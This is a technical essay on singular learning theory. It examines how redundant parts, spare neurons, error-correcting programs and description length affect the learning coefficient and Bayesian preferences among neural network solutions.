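Aoyagi gives a general rule. When the loss is a product of powers $w_j^{2k_j}$ and the volume element contains $w_j^{h_j}$, $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/2k_j$ and $m$ is the number of factors that attain it. For the backup, both factors give ½, so $m = 2$. The rule applies to a sum such as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ only after a change of coordinates. In polar coordinates this sum becomes $r^2$ with volume element $r\,dr\,d\theta$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$. The right coordinates are difficult to find for harder sums. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters.

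Only about one in 7,900 backup solutions contains two excellent copies, with both errors below 0.001, so that either part alone would meet the tolerance. In three quarters of the volume, neither part would meet it alone. But rough copies are common, with both errors below 0.1 in 42% of the volume, compared with 10% for one mechanism beside a free slot.

With a backup, flatness can also change while $\lambda$ stays the same. When $w_1 = 0$, the trace of the Hessian is $2w_2^2$, which falls from 2 to 0 as the second part improves from useless to perfect. The flattest point is the corner, where both parts are perfect and the Hessian is zero, but $\lambda$ is still ½ there.

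**Majority of three.** The vote fails when at least two of the three parts fail, which gives the loss in the table when errors are small. The volume is close to $\tfrac{2\pi}{3}s^{3/2}$. All three errors are below 0.1 in 79% of it, so most of these solutions contain three working copies. Together they occupy about one fifteenth of the volume of a single mechanism with two free slots. The value $\lambda = ¾$ also depends on errors being positive, since $\lambda$ would be ½ if they could be negative and cancel.

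When two parts share a job, with contributions $w_1$ and $w_2$, the low-loss region is a thin strip around the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. It has twice the volume of the single mechanism's region only because the total can be slightly above or below 1. Every split has the same volume, so both parts do at least 1% of the job in 98% of the strip. A learner that favors no split over another would therefore almost always produce a network that uses both parts.

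In the backup and the vote, extra parts raise $\lambda$ by less than their number suggests. Half the parameter count is 1 for the backup and 1½ for the vote, twice the true value of $\lambda$ in each case. None of the arrangements has a smaller $\lambda$ than one mechanism with free slots. The backup has the same $\lambda$ as that mechanism and about eight times the volume at this tolerance, but only if combining its two parts doesn't require any other weight to be accurate. If it requires one more accurate weight, $\lambda$ rises by ½ and the volume falls by a factor of about a thousand.

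### Spare parts are rarely free

A free slot in a real network would be a spare neuron whose weights do not matter. A linear neuron with one incoming weight $b$ and one outgoing weight $a$ adds $ab$ times its input to the output, so it changes the output unless $ab = 0$. Its contribution to the loss is $(ab)^2$, the same expression as for the backup. The spare neuron therefore adds ½ to $\lambda$, more than the 0 of a free slot but less than the 1 that its two weights suggest.

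Aoyagi's exact formula for linear networks shows the same penalty. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and no biases, one hidden unit is enough to fit a target that depends on only one combination of the inputs, and this gives $\lambda = \tfrac32$. A second hidden unit raises $\lambda$ to 2, with $m = 2$. Further units don't raise $\lambda$, because a linear map from two inputs to two outputs has only four coefficients, however many weights produce it.

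*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends this kind of result to nonlinear neurons. Its bound comes from counting terms in the expansion of the network's output, starting with those in which the incoming weights appear to the lowest power. The count stops when adding another term would make the powers sum to more than the number of incoming weights on the spare neurons, or when it reaches the number of their outgoing weights. This count limits how much the spare neurons add to $2\lambda$.

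Suppose the network has one input, one output and the smooth activation function swish, and the correct output is always zero, so that every neuron is spare. The items then require 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on neurons, with one item for each number. One neuron is enough for the first item, so $\lambda$ is at most ½. Three neurons are enough for the first two items, so $\lambda$ is at most 1, and seven are enough for the first three, so $\lambda$ is at most 1½, compared with 7 for half the number of their weights. The bound therefore grows more slowly as spare neurons are added.

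Bushnaq met the problem on a larger scale when he tried to show that Bayesian learning on a network that can run programs predicts almost as well as Bayesian learning on the programs themselves. The argument works if a shorter program leaves more weights free. For transformers that write out intermediate steps, he found it hard to prevent some values of the unused weights from interfering with the computation, and his attempted proofs multiplied the program's length by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.5, for example, the guaranteed prior probability of a 20-bit program would fall from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-30}$.

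Bushnaq leaves open whether a cleverer construction could remove the factor. But his difficulty weakens any argument that assumes surplus capacity places no constraints on the weights. If many weights must have particular values to keep a spare part inactive, that part may constrain the weights nearly as much as a working copy would.

### Silent neurons and duplicated neurons

A spare neuron with $d$ incoming weights, $p$ outgoing weights and a smooth activation function can either be silent or copy another neuron. It is silent if all $p$ outgoing weights are zero, which adds $p/2$ to $\lambda$. It is a copy if all $d$ incoming weights match the other neuron's, and the two neurons can then split each outgoing weight between them in any proportion. With several outputs and a typical split, copying adds $d/2$ to $\lambda$.

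With a single output, the copy adds only $d/4$, because the two neurons' incoming weights can move apart in opposite directions so that their first-order effects cancel. The loss then rises only with the fourth power of the distance they move. For one input and one output, one of Kurumadani's bounds gives the same value, ¼.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Added by a silent neuron | Added by a copy |
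|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| 10 | 1 | ½ | 2½ |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row resembles the example based on Buzaglo and colleagues, in which idle neurons vastly outnumbered copies. That advantage depends on each neuron having only one outgoing weight to switch off. When a neuron feeds ten others, silencing it restricts the parameters about as much as making it a copy does.

Both kinds of surplus can make the Hessian singular. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, studies networks with one hidden layer and calls a parameter setting redundant if a smaller network could compute the same function. He proves that every redundant setting lies on a straight line of settings that all compute that function. Without a penalty on the weights, the Hessian at a redundant setting is therefore singular, and the setting cannot be a strict minimum. He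 also shows that, for random targets and under broad assumptions, the loss curves upwards in every direction at minima without redundancy, so $\lambda$ at those minima is exactly half the parameter count. A singular Hessian in these networks is thus evidence of surplus, but it does not show whether the surplus is a working copy or a silent neuron.

The lines combine into larger flat regions as networks grow. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a two-layer network has $h$ more neurons than it needs, its best solutions form connected flat pieces, each with at least $h$ dimensions.

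Points along a line of equal loss are not necessarily minima. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) studies the effect of duplicating a neuron in a trained network that is too small for its task. If the original neuron had outgoing weight $a$, the duplicates get $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$. The loss is the same and its gradient is zero for every $\gamma$, but most of these points are saddles, where moving in some direction lowers the loss. When error remains, the two neurons can usually reduce it by becoming different from each other.

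Martinelli and colleagues found exceptions when they trained small networks without biases on a task with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of random starting points led to solutions with duplicated neurons. When they added biases, almost all the stable stretches of these lines disappeared. Exact copies at an imperfect solution therefore seem to occur mainly in very restricted networks.

Two neurons with nearly identical incoming weights may also not be copies at all. Martinelli and colleagues often found pairs whose incoming weights approached each other while their outgoing weights grew without limit in opposite directions. Suppose one neuron has incoming weight $w + 0.01$ and outgoing weight 50.5, and the other has $w - 0.01$ and −49.5. With activation function $\sigma$, their sum is approximately

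$$\sigma(wx) + x\,\sigma'(wx).$$

The second term comes from the small difference between the neurons, and a single neuron generally cannot produce it. Removing either neuron would leave an enormous error. In this case, similar weights are evidence that the neurons function as a pair, not that one is redundant. These solutions are almost flat in some directions and sharper than ordinary minima in others, so neither measurement alone would show what the pair does.

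### What width adds in quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues give a closed formula for $\lambda$ in networks whose neurons square their input. With $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ hidden neurons, a typical solution has

$$\lambda = \tfrac12\min\left(K(d+p-1),\ \tfrac12\,p\,d(d+1)\right).$$

Each neuron has $d + p$ weights but counts for only $d + p - 1$, because doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four doesn't change the network's output. The second term is an upper limit set by the number of coefficients in the function the whole network computes.

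For addition modulo 53, their networks have 106 inputs and 53 outputs, so each neuron adds 79 to $\lambda$. A network with 1,024 hidden neurons is still below the ceiling and has $\lambda = 80{,}896$. This is close to half its parameter count, 81,408, so a typical solution is hardly degenerate. If only 128 of the neurons were distinct, the formula with $K = 128$ would give $\lambda = 10{,}112$. A learner guided only by $\lambda$ would strongly favor the solution with fewer distinct neurons if both fitted equally well.

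The trained networks learned to generalise at every width, but their estimated $\lambda$ at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Cullen and colleagues conclude that wider models are not simply "the small model plus redundant neurons". If this is right, extra width gives the network more distinct neurons instead of exact copies or unused ones. Both the minimal-circuit prior and the idea that training fills spare capacity with identical copies would then fail in these networks.

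Redundant neurons also increase $\lambda$, however, which the argument assumes they don't. A silent neuron in this network must have its 53 outgoing weights at zero, which adds at most 26.5 to $\lambda$. An exact copy with its own division of the outgoing weights adds 52.5, since its 106 incoming weights must match the original's in direction but not in size. $\lambda$ would therefore grow with width even if all the extra neurons were silent or duplicated, though more slowly than the 79 per neuron for distinct ones.

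The rate of growth is more informative than the growth itself, if the estimates are accurate enough. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a standard sampling method on linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ hidden units, for which theory gives $\lambda = r(200-r)/2$. The measured values followed the predicted curve, but the fitted coefficients were 13 to 14% too small. An error of that size would still let us distinguish 79 per neuron from 52.5 or 26.5.

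## Error-correcting programs: the argument that simple does not mean short

A majority vote has three working parts, but its learning coefficient is only ¾, half the value given by counting its parameters. In his March 2024 essay *Simple versus Short*, Murfet based a general argument on reductions of this kind. He argued that if two programs are equally short and equally accurate, a Bayesian learner can still prefer one because it gives the right answer even when some of its symbols are misread. Murfet and William Troiani later developed the argument in detail, and in September 2026 they published a revision that narrowed its main claim.

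Programs usually correct errors by repeating work. If Murfet is right, a learner could favour repeated work even when it doesn't improve the fit.

### Programs with error rates

The argument concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Each has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table that lists, for each combination of symbol and state, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move the head. A universal machine can run any such program by keeping the table on a separate tape and looking up entries as needed.

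Tables are discrete, but the volume law for $\lambda$ needs a continuous space of parameters. Murfet therefore assumes that each time the universal machine looks up an entry, it has a small probability of reading a different value. Every possible misreading has its own rate $w_i$, and these rates are the parameters. An exact program is the point where all the rates are zero. The idea of computing with unreliable parts goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a machine can keep errors under control by repeating each step and taking a majority vote.

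Murfet and Troiani are looking for exact programs, but they think that anything that runs a program has some small chance of a read error. They therefore compare two programs by the posterior probability of a small neighbourhood around each. If both programs always give the right answer, $\lambda$ determines which neighbourhood has the higher posterior probability once there is enough data.

For a given number of symbols and states, every table has the same number of entries. All programs in this space are therefore literally the same length, like the padded programs of Buzaglo and colleagues. A "short" program here is one in which many entries don't matter.

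### What a corrected error saves

Take a program that gives the right answer on every input when all the rates are zero. Murfet and Troiani measure the loss near it by

$$H(w) = \sum_x q(x)\,P(\text{wrong answer} \mid x, w)^2,$$

where $q(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs. They show that $H$ gives the same $\lambda$ as the usual logarithmic loss if both the data and the model contain a small, fixed amount of random error. Without that random error, the loss would be proportional to the probability of a wrong answer and not to its square. Every $\lambda$ would then be twice as large, so the ranking of programs would stay the same.

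Suppose that only one misreading is possible, with rate $w$. If the machine reads the entry once, the probability of a wrong answer is $w$, so the loss is $w^2$ and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If the machine instead runs the calculation three times, reading the entry afresh each time, and takes the majority answer, it fails only when at least two reads go wrong. The probability of that is

$$3w^2(1-w) + w^3 = 3w^2 - 2w^3.$$

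At $w = 0.01$ this is about 0.0003 instead of 0.01. The loss is about $9w^4$, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$. If everything else were equal, the voting program would have about $n^{1/4}$ times the posterior weight of the other after $n$ examples, which is a factor of 10 for 10,000 examples.

The general case works the same way. Suppose that $d$ kinds of misreading are possible and that the program gives the right answer whenever at most $C$ of them occur during a run. A wrong answer then requires at least $C+1$ errors. If no rate exceeds $r$, the probability of that many errors is at most a constant times $r^{C+1}$. After squaring, all terms of $H$ below order $2(C+1)$ vanish. The loss therefore stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as every rate is below a constant times $\varepsilon^{1/(2(C+1))}$. Rates that small fill a box whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/(2(C+1))}$, and hence

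$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

For a program that corrects no errors, this is half the parameter count. The majority of three, with $d = 3$ and $C = 1$, attains the bound.

*Simple versus Short* contains an earlier, weaker version of the bound. It covers one symbol with one possible misreading and assumes that the machine reads all other symbols correctly. Murfet showed that $\lambda \le 1/(s+2)$ if the program is robust to $s$ errors in that symbol. For $s = 1$ this gives ⅓, whereas the later formula gives ¼. Each probability in the loss starts at order $s+1$, so its square starts at order $2s+2$. The first proof used only part of this, so its bound is weaker.

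Murfet also described $1/(s+2)$ as what the symbol "costs", compared with ½ for an ordinary one, but adding these values across all the symbols in a program can greatly underestimate $\lambda$. Suppose two symbols back each other up, so that the answer is wrong only if the machine misreads both. The program is then robust to any number of errors in either symbol alone, so each symbol's value is close to zero, and so is their sum. But the loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$, as for the backup in the previous section, so $\lambda$ is ½. The later formula counts errors across all the symbols together and, with $d = 2$ and $C = 1$, gives exactly ½.

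### A machine that looks for an A

Murfet and Troiani work through a small program called detectA, which accepts any string that contains at least one A. It starts in the state "reject" at the first symbol, moves right past each B, and switches to "accept" when it reads an A.

| Symbol and state | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Blank, "reject" | Changes nothing |
| Blank, "accept" | Changes nothing |
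| A, "reject" | Switches to "accept" |
| A, "accept" | Changes nothing |
| B, "reject" | Moves right |
| B, "accept" | Changes nothing |

They run it for two steps on each of the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, and the state after the second step is the answer. Every row, including those that change nothing, specifies a symbol to write, a next state and a move. That allows five misreadings per row (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves), or 30 in all.

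They found that 24 of the 30 errors never change the answer when they occur alone. The other six are a wrong next state in four of the rows and the two wrong moves in the row for B and "reject". With those six ruled out, the program corrects any remaining error that occurs alone. The bound with $d = 24$ and $C = 1$ is then 6, compared with 12 for a program that corrects nothing. Two errors together can still cause a failure. On the string A, for example, the machine may write a B in the first step and then misread "accept" as "reject" in the row for B and "accept".

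This program contains no copies, and most of its tolerance comes from entries it never uses. In the first step the machine is always in the state "reject" and reads an A or a B, so it uses only two of the six rows. What it writes and where it moves in the second step come too late to affect the answer. Therefore 16 of the 24 misreadings are inert surplus that can never change the answer, even in combination. Leaving them out lowers the bound from 6 to 2.

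The true value is lower still. If the machine never misreads "accept" as "reject" in the rows for blank and B, no combination of the other 22 errors can change the answer. When the string starts with A, the machine enters "accept", and every row it might use next keeps it there. When the string starts with B, none of the 22 errors affects the next state or the next symbol it reads. Only two rates have to be small, so $\lambda$ is at most 1. An upper bound can therefore be several times too high, so one cannot rank two programs by comparing their bounds.

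With all 30 misreadings allowed, each of the six excluded rates adds at most ½, so $\lambda$ is at most 4, compared with 15 for half the parameter count. Murfet and Troiani also calculated the Hessian and found that the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. Of the 26 flat directions, 24 are the misreadings that do no harm on their own. The other two offset more errors in one entry with fewer in another. Starting from an exact program, that would require a negative error rate, so a learner could not use them.

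They compared detectA with a program that a random search had found for the same task. For the one misreading they examined in both programs, the coefficient was the same, ½. The example is good evidence that $\lambda$ reflects which parts of a program matter, but much weaker evidence that $\lambda$ favours error correction over a plain program.

### Copies in space and repetition in time

Suppose a program has 20 entries, each with one possible misreading, and any misreading spoils the run. The table compares ways of making the program more reliable, assuming for now that the part that combines the results never fails. In each case, $\lambda$ equals the bound.

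| Arrangement | $d$ | $C$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, run once | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Two copies, either suffices | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| Three copies, majority | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| Five copies, majority | 100 | 2 | 16.7 |
| One copy run three times, majority | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| One copy run five times, majority | 20 | 2 | 3.3 |

Separate copies let the program correct more errors, but they also add entries that can go wrong. Two copies do no better than one, and $\lambda$ approaches 20 as the number of voting copies grows. Running the same code again adds no entries, so $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

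When Murfet remarked that error correction is easy to arrange, he meant running the program several times and taking a vote, which makes the running time longer. A learner guided by $\lambda$ alone would accept the longer running time, while a speed prior would penalize it. Neither the essay's argument nor the later bound implies that the learner would prefer a second copy of the code.

### When the correcting part can fail

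A program that runs itself three times needs extra entries to save the input, start again and count the votes. If nothing protects those entries, each adds ½ to $\lambda$. The program in the table would then have $\lambda = 5 + v/2$, where $v$ is the number of extra entries, and repetition would lower $\lambda$ only if $v$ is below 10. For a program with $k$ entries the limit is $k/2$, so if $v$ is fixed, repetition would lower $\lambda$ in any sufficiently long program.

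This estimate assumes that an error in one run spoils only that run. But a Turing machine may keep the saved input and the votes on the tape it uses for calculation, so a single wrong move could overwrite them and spoil later runs too. Ilir Çapuni and Péter Gács have constructed Turing machines that withstand certain patterns of faults. Their work does not settle whether such a design lowers $\lambda$ once its own entries can fail, which Murfet and Troiani called an important open question in an earlier version of their work.

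In their model, no program can correct every single error. The answer is the state after the last step, so if the machine misreads the next state in that step, no later step can correct it. With all misreadings allowed, $C$ is therefore 0 and the bound is only half the parameter count. The 2026 revision therefore fixes a list of allowed misreadings in advance. Its bound applies only to that restricted space, and Murfet and Troiani explicitly make no claim about $\lambda$ on the full space.

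One can still derive something about the full space. If $d_J$ of the $d$ misreadings are on the allowed list, each of the others adds at most ½, so

$$\lambda \le \frac{d_J}{2(C+1)} + \frac{d - d_J}{2}.$$

For detectA this gives $6 + 3 = 9$, which is still well below 15, so an unprotected last step doesn't cancel the benefit of protecting everything before it. But the inequality does not show that adding a correction mechanism lowers $\lambda$, because a plain program has fewer entries that matter.

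The result also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a built-in list. Such a machine never executes that part, so errors in it have no effect and $\lambda$ cannot reflect how that part works. They know of no theory of how much of the geometry stays the same from one universal machine to another.

### Fresh errors and lasting errors

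The main difference between the model and a neural network is that the universal machine draws a new error each time it reads an entry, whereas a network with a wrong weight uses the same wrong value every time.

This removes the benefit of repetition. In the program that votes over three runs, a lasting error in one entry spoils all three runs, so the probability of a wrong answer is $w$ again instead of about $3w^2$. In the 20-entry example, $\lambda$ returns to 10 however often the machine repeats the run. The values for separate copies don't change, because each copy has its own entries and an error in one copy doesn't affect the others.

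The arrangements that beat a single run therefore lose their advantage, and the ones that survive are no better than a single copy. Copies are still penalized less than their parameter count suggests. Three voting copies have a coefficient of 15, although half their parameter count is 30. Counting parameters would therefore overestimate the penalty, but a learner would have no reason to add copies even at the lower penalty.

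Looped networks like Musat's are an example of repetition because every pass uses the same weights. If a wrong weight makes each pass return $1 + \delta$ when the right answer is 1, the average over any number of passes is also $1 + \delta$. Parallel attention heads have separate weights, so they correspond to separate copies.

Networks can also correct lasting errors without a copy. Suppose a network should output 1 and computes $\min(1, 2(1+\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the error in some weight. Any $\delta$ above −½ leaves the output at exactly 1, so this weight adds nothing to $\lambda$. Digital electronics uses the same principle when each stage restores a slightly wrong voltage to a standard level. $\lambda$ falls only if the cut-off is exact. A smooth function that merely flattens out near 1 reduces the curvature but leaves $\lambda$ at ½.

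Bushnaq considered a similar idea for transformers when discussing his early sketch, *Proof idea: SLT to AIT*. Murfet objected that error correction could make $\lambda$ smaller than the number of bits a program uses. Bushnaq replied that he had been thinking about blocks that correct errors in a network's activations, but did not yet know whether they would improve his bound. He had expected to store each bit of a program with less than one effective parameter, but this had proved harder than he thought. He later replaced the sketch, which he warned "contains many mistakes", with a finished version.

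Some training methods, such as dropout, produce new errors. A second copy then lowers the training loss, so training favours it directly. Murfet's argument, however, concerns a preference between programs with the same loss.

### Backup heads as a possible instance

*Simple versus Short* suggests that backup heads are a good candidate for error correction in trained networks, although Murfet wrote that nobody knows whether training favors error correction.

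The calculations above make backup heads a weaker candidate than they first seem. A backup head is a copy in space, so the closest entry in the table is the pair in which either copy suffices. That pair has the same $\lambda$ as a single copy beside unused entries. The backup could still be favoured if silencing a spare head constrains many weights, as it can for neurons with many outgoing connections. But that advantage would come from avoiding those constraints and would have little to do with error correction.

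Murfet's other candidate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A system that takes control of its surroundings might keep them in familiar states and so need only a simple strategy. This would correct errors without duplicating a mechanism.

One reader of the essay concluded that many nearby models can have a similar loss because of error correction, and not only because a model uses few parameters. Murfet agreed, and this holds in his model, where correcting every single error removes all the curvature at an exact program. Another reader, who was unsure of having followed the mathematics, took the claim to be that training selects programs "robust to errors in their inputs". That is a different property, because in Murfet's model the machine always receives the exact input, and the errors occur when it reads the program.

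The same reader connected the idea with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. On this view, a large network runs many short programs at once, and each must keep correcting the interference from the others. Interference resembles Murfet's fresh errors in that it changes from input to input. But it makes the network's outputs worse, so the ordinary pressure to reduce training loss can explain why a network would learn to correct it.

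In a later review of the essay, Murfet called its calculations "elementary but somewhat gross" and preferred the treatment he had written with Troiani. He still thought the underlying idea was correct and important. That idea, which he and Troiani call structural Bayesianism, is that a Bayesian learner can distinguish programs that compute the same function, because those programs respond differently to small changes. This idea is broader than a preference for error correction, and it can count against a copy as well as for one.

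## Whether robustness is description length in a different code

One kind of robustness can be measured in bits, although Murfet contrasted robustness with shortness. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which solution a network has reached. Both know the architecture and give every parameter setting the same probability in advance. A solution that fills a fraction $V$ of parameter space then has probability $V$, and an efficient code can name it in about $\log_2(1/V)$ bits. A solution that tolerates larger changes to its weights fills more of the space, so it takes fewer bits to name.

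The next table converts the volumes of the five small arrangements, at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, into bits.

| Arrangement | Working parts | Share of the space | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, either suffices | 2 | 0.0079 | 7 |
| Shared job | 2 | 0.0020 | 9 |
| One mechanism | 1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.000065 | 14 |
| Two parts, both necessary | 2 | 0.00000079 | 20 |

The backup pair has twice as many working parts as the single mechanism, yet its description is 3 bits shorter. If "simple" means short in this code, training could favor simple solutions and still keep some redundant parts. The drawback is that the code is specific to one network.

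### A two-part code with the network as its language

Urdshals and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem about two-part codes. The sender first names a probability distribution that the network can represent, then sends the data encoded with that distribution. Because a network can represent infinitely many distributions, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list that has a member within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each one. Encoding with the listed member instead of the original adds at most $\varepsilon$ bits per example on average. A member whose neighbourhood fills a share $V(\varepsilon)$ of parameter space gets a name of length $\log(1/V(\varepsilon))$.

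A small tolerance makes the name long, while a large one wastes bits on each of the $n$ examples. Without constants and the logarithmic correction, the total waste is

$$\lambda\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + n\varepsilon,$$

which is smallest at $\varepsilon = \lambda/n$. With $\lambda = 100$ and a million examples, the best tolerance is 0.0001 and the waste is about 1,470 bits (using natural logarithms and then converting to bits). A tolerance ten times finer wastes about 1,680 bits, and one ten times coarser about 2,440.

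With a tolerance proportional to $1/n$, Urdshals and colleagues prove that the excess code length, compared with a sender who knows the true distribution, is

$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. These are the complexity terms of the free energy, so among equally accurate solutions, a Bayesian learner favours those with short names. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat each long chunk of training text as a single example.

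The theorem names distributions, not mechanisms. $V(\varepsilon)$ includes every parameter setting that produces the right outputs, by any mechanism. If two mechanisms for the same function each fill $2^{-100}$ of the space, the function's name has 99 bits, and that name does not identify which mechanism the network uses. Learning anything about copies requires applying the volume law to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

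In that local version, each extra ½ in $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, or about 10 bits for a million examples. By the earlier counts, a spare neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight adds 10 bits if it is silent and 50 bits if it copies another neuron. With ten outgoing weights, it adds 100 bits in either case. A program can leave out a part without using any bits, but a network of fixed size includes every neuron, and its code needs extra bits to specify that a spare one is silent.

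### How many bits each weight needs

A computer stores weights on a grid. If all $N$ weights use the same spacing $h$, each grid cell has volume $h^N$. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a cell should be no larger than the low-loss region, which at the limit gives $h^N \approx \varepsilon^\lambda$. Each weight has about $1/h$ possible values, so it needs

$$b = \log_2\tfrac{1}{h} \approx \frac{\lambda}{N}\log_2\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

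bits. For a network with 1,000 weights and a tolerance of 0.001, the logarithm is about 10. Without degeneracy, $\lambda$ is 500 and each weight needs 5 bits, for a total of 5,000. With $\lambda = 100$, each weight needs 1 bit, for a total of 1,000.

This is only a rough guide to rounding, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For example, if two weights lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ is free and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ the formula gives 5 bits per weight, or a spacing of about 0.03. Rounding can then move $w_1$ by 0.016 and raise the loss to 0.00024, over 200 times the tolerance. A good code would use all 10 bits for $w_1$ and none for $w_2$, but a uniform grid gives both weights the same number of bits.

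### Rounding the weights of Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared $\lambda$ with compressibility in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They limited every weight to between $-m$ and $m$, rounded it to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels, and chose $m$ to keep the loss as low as possible. They then looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Separately, they estimated $\lambda$ by running a random walk on the weights near their trained values and recording how far the loss rose.

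Over a wide range of checkpoints, this critical number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2$ of about 0.98). The estimated $\lambda$ also rose through training, smoothly in all but the three smallest models. So as these models learned more, their weights could be rounded less and their descriptions had to be longer.

The high $R^2$ overstates how well the fits support the theory. The formula makes the *logarithm* of the number of levels proportional to $\lambda$, so it predicts an exponential curve, although a short stretch of an exponential can look straight. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. Because $\lambda$ grows during training, anything else that grows steadily would correlate with it. Urdshals and colleagues report similar curves when they plot the critical number of levels against the training step.

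The predicted amounts are also far off. At a loss rise of 0.5, the logarithm in the formula is 1, so each weight should need $\lambda/N$ bits. The estimates of $\lambda$ are in the hundreds. A value of 500 in the largest model would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas even three levels take 1.6 bits per weight. Part of the gap may arise because the formula holds for small tolerances and 0.5 is large.

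Urdshals and colleagues consider values in the hundreds unrealistic for networks of this size. They add that the sampling method lacks a full theoretical justification for neural networks, and that its results depend on a temperature setting. The only principled value for that setting gives unstable estimates. They therefore compare $\lambda$ only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings. The experiment is fair evidence that the estimates track something about compressibility, but it does not confirm the formula.

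Other ways of disturbing the weights gave less regular results. When each weight was changed by a random percentage, checkpoints with a larger $\lambda$ mostly tolerated less noise, as expected. The relationship was more complicated when the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, probably because the weights change in size during training.

### A bound on prediction error

Bushnaq gives parameter volume a second role that normally belongs to description length. A Bayesian learner starts with equal probability for all parameter settings and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, updating after each one. Pick any setting $w^*$ as a benchmark. Let $V$ be the share of parameter space whose log-probabilities match those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input, and let $C = \log_2(1/V)$. After $n$ labels,

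$$\text{learner's total error} \le C + n\varepsilon + \text{total error of } w^*.$$

The probability that the learner gives to the whole series of labels is the average of the probabilities given by all parameter settings. This average is at least the contribution from the settings that match $w^*$. Those settings make up $2^{-C}$ of the space, and each gives the labels at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them. Taking logarithms yields the bound.

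For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to locate $w^*$ with a tolerance of 0.01, and $w^*$ loses 0.2 bits per label. After 10,000 labels the learner has lost at most 1,000 + 100 + 2,000 = 3,100 bits. The 1,000 bits for finding a good predictor are lost only once, so they matter less as labels accumulate. In the corresponding bound for learning over programs, the length of the shortest program replaces $C$.

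The bound holds even if the inputs change over time, which the standard results of singular learning theory do not allow. In exchange, the settings that count towards $V$ must match $w^*$ on all inputs, while $\lambda$ depends on the average loss over the training distribution. Bushnaq guesses that $C$ tends to be smaller than the corresponding number of bits for the training distribution. But the stricter condition leaves less volume, so one would expect $C$ to be larger at the same tolerance.

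The difference affects copies. In the earlier example, one head selects the name that occurs once and the other selects the name that comes first. On training sentences where both rules are right, either head can compensate if the other fails, which enlarges the low-loss region. Where the rules disagree, networks that rely on different heads give different outputs, and the backup does not reduce $C$.

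### Is a network one more programming language?

Description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate one language into the other. Bushnaq asks whether a network's parameters behave like another such language, and splits the question into two conjectures.

The first conjecture is that a learner over programs predicts nearly as well as any setting $w^*$ of a network. Its extra error would be at most the sum of $C$, the length of a program that describes the architecture, and a small allowance for rounding. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

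The second conjecture is the reverse, that a learner over network parameters predicts nearly as well as any program. Its extra error would be at most the program's length, plus the bits needed to set up a universal machine inside the network, plus a tolerance. Bushnaq expects this to fail for many architectures, because not every architecture can simulate a computer. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can run programs, but he has not found a proof even for them, because unused weights interfere with the computation.

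If only the first conjecture holds, anything with a short description in the network's code also has a fairly short program, but a short program may need a very long description in the network's code, or have none at all. For example, the instruction "do it twice" is short in a programming language but has no equivalent in an ordinary transformer. The network's prior can therefore be called a preference for short descriptions, but that doesn't imply a preference for short programs.

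Other work supports this distinction. Musat shows that the smallest possible weights of a looped network track program length, but a prior that falls exponentially with that measure is improper because its total probability is infinite. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives for transformers would achieve the best possible compression, up to an additive constant, as computing resources grow. It also warns that they may be hard to optimise. A transformer's description length can therefore be close to the language-independent one, but only if someone designs the training objective to make it so.

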